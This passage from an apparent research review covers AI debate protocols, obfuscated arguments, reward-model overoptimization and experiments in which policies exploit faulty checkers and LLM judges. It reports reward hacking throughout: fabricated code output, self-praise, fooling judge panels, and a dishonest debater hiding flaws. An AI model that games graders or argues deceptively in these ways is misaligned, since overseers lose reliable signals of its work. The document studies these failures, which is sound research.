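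RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers chose to be hard to factor, illustrates the problem. The honest debater can show that it is not prime, using fast tests that do not find its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot always know which without factoring RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and nearly all of the resulting claims are true.

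Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They worried more about their physics debates, where a dishonest debater could repeatedly add a claim that sounded reasonable and had about a 50% chance of being false if the overall answer was wrong. After enough steps, the argument usually contained several useful false claims, but nobody knew which ones were false. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all of the physics questions they were studying.

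This can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes about individual steps. If one step in 1,000 is false, a random check finds it one time in 1,000, and the judge correctly approves the step the other 999 times. In the max–min formula, a critique that would defeat the wrong answer exists, but the critic can't find it. In practice, the minimum covers only the critiques a real critic can produce.

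In the examples Barnes and Christiano worked through, the debaters' estimates for a single step often differed very little, and the widest gap was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

They conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search or that fail only if they contain many flaws. They also believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

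### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. Their debate works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
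4. They repeat the process with that claim, for higher stakes each time, until a person judges the last one.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability was, but only if she correctly said whether it was too high or too low. Suppose she splits a false statement into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, it will be off by about 0.01, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she cannot locate.

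But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many claims a little, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument to win. An argument has stability ρ if changing each claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose the conclusion is whatever most studies of a drug support. If two-thirds of them find that the drug works, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If only 50 out of 99 do, ρ is 50, because an error in any one of those 50 would overturn the majority. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000.

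Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she has a stable argument and can judge her own claims. An honest Bob can win on average against any dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore protects against false acceptances but can produce false rejections. If the players reach equilibrium and nearly all questions have suitable arguments, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly.

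Their proof shows that such a Bob exists, but it uses a procedure that requires the true answers and does not show developers how to train him. The computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes at each step. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

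*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler version for the same kinds of problem. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each claim matters. If Alice is lying and ρ is 4, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level. With three levels and 99 claims to choose from at each, there are 970,299 final claims, but Bob still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie in a single debate.

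In this version, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. The earlier guarantee held only on average, and Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers.

Stability does not guarantee that Alice combined the evidence sensibly. If 50 studies rely on the same faulty data, counting them as independent evidence gives a misleading majority. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the lack of a good way to combine correlated evidence as one reason debate may fail on fuzzy research tasks.

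### Human errors in unknown places

Both protocols treat the human verdict on the final claim as the truth. If people wrongly believe that 2 is not a prime, even the best possible debate will lead to the answer 75. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes "good human input". Human errors follow patterns, such as the confirmation bias that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues discuss in *Confirmation Bias* (2026).

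A single error by the judge can change who wins. Suppose that in the prime-counting debate the judge is right about every number below one million except one, which it wrongly labels prime. Alice claims 78,499 primes and, at each division, assigns the extra prime to the part that contains this number. Every other count she gives is true, so Bob's only honest objection leads to the number the judge gets wrong. Alice wins with a false total, although the judge is right about 99.9999% of numbers.

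In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a protocol that could tolerate such errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions from a specified distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. He lets Bob mark up to that share of questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would survive whichever share ε of the questions people got wrong.

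If ε is 1%, Bob can change the verdict on 10,000 of the million numbers. Alice can no longer establish any exact total, even the true one. She can still defend the claim that there are fewer than 100,000 primes, because wrongly counting 10,000 more numbers as prime would raise the total only to 88,498. The protocol therefore supports less precise conclusions, which a limited number of human errors cannot overturn.

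Bob can't list every question he would reject, so Irving borrows the idea behind cross-examination. The developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts, and ask him about each question as it comes up. They also test him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving hasn't solved that problem yet. Irving is also unsure how much of the guarantee would remain for players with limited computing power.

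Chen and colleagues use a similar kind of robustness to do without the second debater. If a conclusion still holds when a small share of the human answers are wrong, a checker can test a few answers instead of all of them. They suggest making more tasks robust by taking the majority answer of several people, but this is vulnerable to shared errors, as is a vote among judges.

It is also hard to decide which questions the share ε refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might learn to end most debates on questions from that 1%. Developers can observe which questions the debaters reach, but they would still have to assume that people answer those reliably. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of Irving's post, added that human error rates change with tiredness, time pressure and manipulation.

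Even rare errors by the judge could lead to many wrong answers during training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who do not know the judge's standards and have to learn them from its verdicts. They prove that on some problems the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k if the judge gets k rounds wrong. If d is 20, wrong verdicts in 1% of rounds could lead to wrong answers in something like 20% of them. By comparison, in ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown a label after each guess, its error rate eventually approaches the share of labels that are wrong. The debate result concerns the hardest problems, so typical debates may be less sensitive to the judge's errors.

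The size of ε therefore matters, and Wei Dai, another reader of the post, asked Irving how anyone would set it. Many of the questions that developers want people to judge have no known answers to compare with. Wei Dai also doubted that enough arguments would be robust. If a dispute depends on a few facts, these are a tiny share of all possible questions, and Bob could rewrite every one of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) leaves a similar gap in its guarantees for a person checking a single model, because each application has to supply its own limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly.

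Irving answered that, in some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time could produce better judgements, and developers could estimate ε by comparing ordinary judgements with these. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate at which debate is still useful, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

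## Training experiments in which the grader's errors are known

Developers may never find out how often people misjudge the questions they are asked. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what counts as true and then using a grader that errs in a known way. The simplest of these experiments train one policy without an opponent.

### A large reward model in place of the truth

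The classic example is OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which examines how far a policy can optimise a reward model before the policy's answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

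On average, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. On single questions, the gold score was more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was a ramble about tornadoes. The proxy scored it at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top choice was an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

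Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the average gold score R for each method. They measured how far the policy had moved by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The two curves are:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how much the policy gains from the proxy at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

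The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of β times that distance.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, which made the peak higher and moved it to a larger KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so β accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For example, if α is 1 and a larger proxy lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20, and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

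Gao and colleagues chose the formulas to fit their measurements and did not derive them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-N formula, chosen after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score rose less for a policy with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion because the larger policy started from a higher score, but both scores peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for policies that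 can.

### How much more preference data helps

The proxy reward models that Gao and colleagues studied in 2022 did little better than chance until they were trained on about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped, but the researchers found no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one based on a simple selection problem.

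Suppose that the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m answers then beats the average by about σ × √(2 ln m). A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and in this model it carries no information about any others. However well a developer uses the data, the policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of those 2M answers, or of the share p of them that suit the question. A limit K on the KL divergence restricts selection in a similar way. Together these give:

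gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The developer wastes data if K is much smaller than the logarithm, and the policy starts to exploit the proxy's errors if K is much larger. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by ln 10, or about 2.3, which in best-of-N means drawing about ten times as many answers. The returns are poor, however. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the bound by only 37%.

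Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, one based on ln M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. The √(ln M) curve fit clearly better than the ln M curve only for the larger proxies. The trend held when random noise changed a third of the preference labels, although the fit was a little looser.

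The formula gives the ceiling, but a developer without the gold model would not know when to stop to reach it. Every question in this experiment supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more questions. The smallest covered only two, so the gain may come from the variety of questions as much as from the number of comparisons. Instead of training a policy, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N or reweighted a fixed pool of answers with the KL solution described earlier. A trained policy could move to answers outside the pool, where the proxy may make errors that this experiment could not reveal.

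### Errors planted in a correct checker

Reward models make many errors at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one error. Egashira and colleagues started with a checker that was always right and added one error at a time. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps with an algorithm closely related to GRPO. They chose a difficulty at which both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with the correct checker.

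After training, they tested each policy on 500 new problems with the correct checker:

| Error planted in the checker | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
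| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delay, in which accuracy rises more slowly but ends up at a similar level. However, when half of OLMo's correct answers were rejected, its accuracy was still 13 points short at the end of training.

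The checker that accepted near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, the policy's answers were close enough that nearly all of them earned the reward, which left almost nothing to learn from. Rewarding "Certainly" had the same effect. The policy opened with "Certainly!" and then did the sum as before, mostly correctly, but the reward no longer trained it to improve. For Qwen, training also explains less of the accuracy at the plateaus than it appears to, because making the untrained model's word choices less random was enough to raise its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

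The word "Python" caused a collapse because the policy wrote a short program and presented made-up output as the result of running it, instead of adding the word to a normal solution. In one example it gave −33.054 for the problem above, whose answer is 79.637. The checker rewarded this every time, so training replaced a method that often gave the right answer with one that almost never did.

The results were similar across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same three outcomes.

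### Why the starting error rate does not predict the result

"Certainly" and "python" are both single words that guarantee a reward, but one was much worse than the other. To explain why, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated using the correct checker. Suppose that two of four answers are correct, which gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase then has a conditional advantage of +1 if it appears only in the two correct answers, 0 if it appears in one correct and one wrong answer, and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones.

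They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted anything containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
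| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads whether it is common or rare, because training on correct answers promotes it too. The policy keeps solving problems but stops improving. If the conditional advantage is negative, the result depends on how common the phrase is. "Reason step by", which came from the instructions, was the more common phrase, and the policy ended up repeating the instructions over and over without answering. "Let me verify" was rarer. The policy used it less as it learned to answer correctly, and the grader's error did hardly any harm.

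The checkers for "to the result" and "reason step by" began with nearly the same error rate, but the policies finished at 68% and 2%. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, leaving only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because the checker trained them to aim consistently too high or too low.

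At the other extreme, the checker that rejected correct answers in English rejected nearly all correct answers at the start of training, but this only caused a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Judged by Youden's J at the start of training, this checker would have looked almost useless.

The same error can also affect two policies differently. A small Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models did not affect it. But the model collapsed with most of the checkers that accepted near misses, perhaps because it could already get close to the right answer and had little to gain by being exact.

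An error is also much less dangerous if the grader makes it only some of the time. When "python" earned the reward in 80% of cases, training was very slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policies stopped exploiting the word. This fits the theory of random errors, since a correct answer always earned the reward and so earned more on average than using the word.

### Occasional access to a correct grader

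A developer might be able to use a much better grader for a small part of training. Egashira and colleagues tried this by switching to the correct checker at regular intervals. Using it in one step out of ten was enough to make the policy improve late instead of reaching a plateau. With "python", the policy still collapsed, only a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse required using the correct checker in every second step.

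In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so training steps that used it neither helped nor harmed the policy, which learned only from steps that used the correct checker. A developer who used this method would therefore waste many training steps and still have a policy that can trigger the error.

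### Random flips, and what Qwen already knew

Some policies can learn despite many random grading errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped the rewards on a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned 1 and every correct answer earned 0. With 40% of problems flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. With 50% flipped, the rewards carried no information and training failed.

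These errors gave the policy very little to exploit. It could not tell which problems had flipped rewards, and it probably saw few of them twice, because the 150 steps reported by Lv and colleagues covered at most a third of their 57,000 problems. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole problems because they expected errors on individual answers to do even less damage, but the evidence on this is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on programming tasks in which flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2.

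Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that most of the improvement did not come from accurate rewards. They ignored the answers and rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2% but later fell because the policy kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space for an answer. Qwen could evidently solve many of these problems already and only had to be trained to reason at length. Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well than Qwen, tolerated flipped rewards poorly.

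It may also be unusually easy to raise Qwen models' scores on MATH-500. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, and the gains mostly disappeared on a newer test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 55% of them, which suggests that it had seen many of the problems before. Researchers still disagree about what explains the gains.

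Wrong answer keys are a harder test than flips, because they can reward a mistake the policy already tends to make. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced keys with the wrong answer each model gave most often in 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. In a similar experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the average drop in score across five mathematics tests grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

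### Biases planted in a rubric judge

For open-ended tasks, developers often use a rubric judge, a language model that scores each answer against a written list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in such a judge. One copy of a model scored the answer normally, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if it found a particular feature. The features were certain words, a rigid three-part format, blessings and other warm phrases, and praise of the answer itself.

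They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering medical questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs:

| Task and bias | Step when exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 0.86 |
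| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The odds ratio measures much the same thing as conditional advantage, and on both tasks the policy found biases with higher odds ratios sooner. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

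Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. On a separate test of medical answers, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge, but only 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. This resembles the arithmetic results, in which the triggers associated with wrong answers were the ones that caused collapse. But the arithmetic policies dropped a rare trigger of this kind, whereas this policy eventually learned to praise itself. This may be because the two experiments reward triggers differently. The arithmetic checker gave a correct answer no extra reward for containing the trigger phrase, but the biased judge added 0.5 to any score for self-praise, so even a good answer could score higher by including it.

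The policy never exploited warm phrases in the instruction task or the three-part format in the medical task. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them during training, so longer training might have changed the result. How hard a feature is to produce also matters. When asked to use the three-part format, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the instruction task, the format spread slowly even after the policy had discovered it.

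The "truth" in these runs was the score from the unbiased copy of the judge, which still has biases of its own. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the gold judge, the stand-in for the truth.

### Structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The structure largely determines whether training slows down, stalls or collapses, and the rate determines how much is lost in each case. In the arithmetic experiments, OLMo reached 87% with a checker that accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but only 2% with one that at first accepted about one in eight, because those answers contained the phrase "reason step by".

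This conclusion is well supported for a narrow range of cases. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for long tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

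Planted errors show what a given kind of error can do, but not how often real graders make it. In the survey, natural errors harmed training in some cases but not others. One set of programming tests accepted many wrong programs, which inflated the reward by 8.4 points. Even so, the policy did not learn to produce more of them over 800 steps, and its accuracy on new problems was unaffected. In five of ten runs with a language model judging mathematics answers, the policy found something the judge would accept and collapsed, usually by submitting nothing.

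Egashira and colleagues also knew what each trigger was and had a correct checker with which to calculate its conditional advantage, whereas a developer with a natural grader has neither. Their three-word phrases all appeared in at least 5% of the untrained model's answers, so we can learn little from the experiment about triggers that are extremely rare at first. Real graders also have many errors, which can interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" error with the rejection of English, OLMo collapsed completely, but Qwen was only delayed because it switched to Chinese and didn't need the word.

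## Self-play against a judge that has no answer key

A planted error has a known trigger, but a developer who uses an ordinary language model as the judge does not know in advance which mistakes it will make. Zhou's self-play experiment uses such a judge, and the model trains on its own verdicts. Zhou measures true accuracy with an answer key that the model never sees.

### A model that grades itself

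The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Each of its two rounds had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. Acting as the judge, the same model reads each question and answer and gives a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. If a question has both accepted and rejected answers, the training program pairs one of each.
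4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training on pairs of answers, makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The 93.8% and 20.2% figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds. When training continued for five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy still showed no clear change.

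Qwen3-4B gets about 84% of similar problems right when it reasons at length, but Zhou turned off its reasoning mode and required a short reply in a rigid format. The headline figures therefore describe a policy working on problems it usually gets wrong under these restrictions, and most people would not use the model this way.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from the judge's two error rates. The judge accepts some of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones:

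acceptance = accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of correct ones. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209. After training, the rates were 90.6% and 3.5%, and the formula gives 0.716. Zhou reports a gap of 0.735, which is slightly larger because it averages three runs, whereas these error rates come from one of them.

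More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training. Training added the rest by changing the wrong answers so that the judge accepted more of them.

A more accurate policy has a smaller gap because it gives fewer wrong answers. With the judge's error rates after training, the gap would be 0.72 for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 0.15 for one that is right 80% of the time. A small gap can therefore occur even with a poor judge. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason at length, the gap after training was only 0.086, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model started at 89% accuracy and the gap was slightly negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

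Zhou also gives an upper bound of 1 − accuracy on the gap. The bound holds by arithmetic for any judge, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. How close training comes to the bound is more informative. In the main experiment, the gap reached 0.735 and the bound was 0.791.

### Testing other explanations

The judge was the same model as the policy, so training might have made it more lenient. Zhou checked this by having the original, untrained model judge the new answers to 128 problems. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

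DPO itself might also have caused the rise, regardless of the reward. In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and the method but chose the pairs with the answer key. The gap moved by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by three points. This shows that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. But such a small gain from a perfect grader also suggests that the training was too short to teach the policy much with any grader. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward can rise without accuracy, but weaker evidence of how much the judge's errors hurt accuracy.

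The same result appears when the judge is a separate model and the policy writes out its reasoning. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen policies on GSM8K against fixed judges. The policies started at 33% and 61% accuracy. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the acceptance rate reached 100% as the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

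For example, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a wrong solution to a problem about how many pictures three people drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

Wang ran the same kind of control with an answer key. The control raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it's possible that no grader would have improved it in so short a run. These runs also had no KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization*, a policy trained against a small judge on the same problems learned to exploit it by adding extra brackets and HTML tags, and a KL penalty prevented most of this.

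Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points and the false positive rate rose from 54% to 75–82%. Neither rose in the other two runs. Accuracy did not change significantly in any run. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a developer who trained this model once could easily have missed the problem.

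### Other judges, and panels of judges

If the policy had learned quirks of one particular judge, a different judge should catch the errors. Zhou gave the Qwen3-4B policy's answers to four other models and to a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all did. The table shows the share of wrong answers each accepted in one run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
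| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

All the judge models accepted more wrong answers after training, including those the policy had never trained against. Llama was fooled least, and the panel did barely better than Llama alone. Across all three runs, the panel's average rose to 65%.

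The panel failed partly because its members made the same mistakes. Three judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have unanimously accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after. The real panel accepted 55% after training, which is not much more, because by then the individual judges were accepting so many wrong answers.

A larger judge helps somewhat. In Wang's experiments with the smaller policy, Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters ended up accepting 99%, 86% and 47% of wrong answers. An OLMo judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 89%, so size mattered less across families. Wang also found less transfer between judges than Zhou did. Answers that fooled the two larger Qwen judges had limited success against a small Llama judge, and those that fooled the smallest Qwen judge had almost none.

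When Zhou included the panel in training and rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept answers that look more plausible. Under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer, the panel is also more likely to accept such answers, so the policy can get more wrong answers accepted just by making them look more plausible. The explanation depends on all the judges responding to the same kind of plausibility, which fits these results better than it fits the weak transfer that Wang found.

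Averaging scores has a similar limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all J judges share and a part u that is independent for each judge. The error of the average then has variance:

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

If both variances are 1, going from one judge to five lowers the total from 2 to 1.2, but no number of judges can lower it below 1. A policy or a best-of-N search can still exploit the shared part. Disagreement among the judges depends only on u, so it doesn't show when this happens. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect the shared error from the scores alone, just as no one can tell from the training record which accepted answers are wrong. Detecting it requires outside evidence of quality, such as Zhou's answer key.

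Judges can also share false negatives. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They set the judges to be strict so that the models would learn to abstain. The 750 training questions included some about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and each model answered 12 of these correctly. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the two models declined to answer 85% and 95% of new questions of this kind that they had previously got right. Training with a single judge had much the same effect. In those runs, the models still gave the right capital in at least 90% of cases when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

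### A policy that votes on its own answers

A policy can also judge its own answers by vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded the ones that matched the most common result. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new problems matched that of a model trained with an answer key. On the third and largest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

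This policy earned full reward because its answers matched each other. In a similar run in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer, the same answer it gave for other problems.

The vote in these experiments changed along with the policy, but Yue and Vance took the vote once, from the untrained model. They rewarded the policy for matching that vote, or for abstaining when the untrained model's answers disagreed. The policy could not change the vote, so it earned nothing by agreeing on an arbitrary answer. On new questions, this method scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with an answer key. However, the answer key taught these models very few new facts, so its results were easy to match.

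### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first tried to improve the judge by telling it to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if it was uncertain. On the subset of 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and the program accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. With this procedure, called commit-first judging, the false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt. A Llama judge using the same procedure had a false positive rate of 3.5%.

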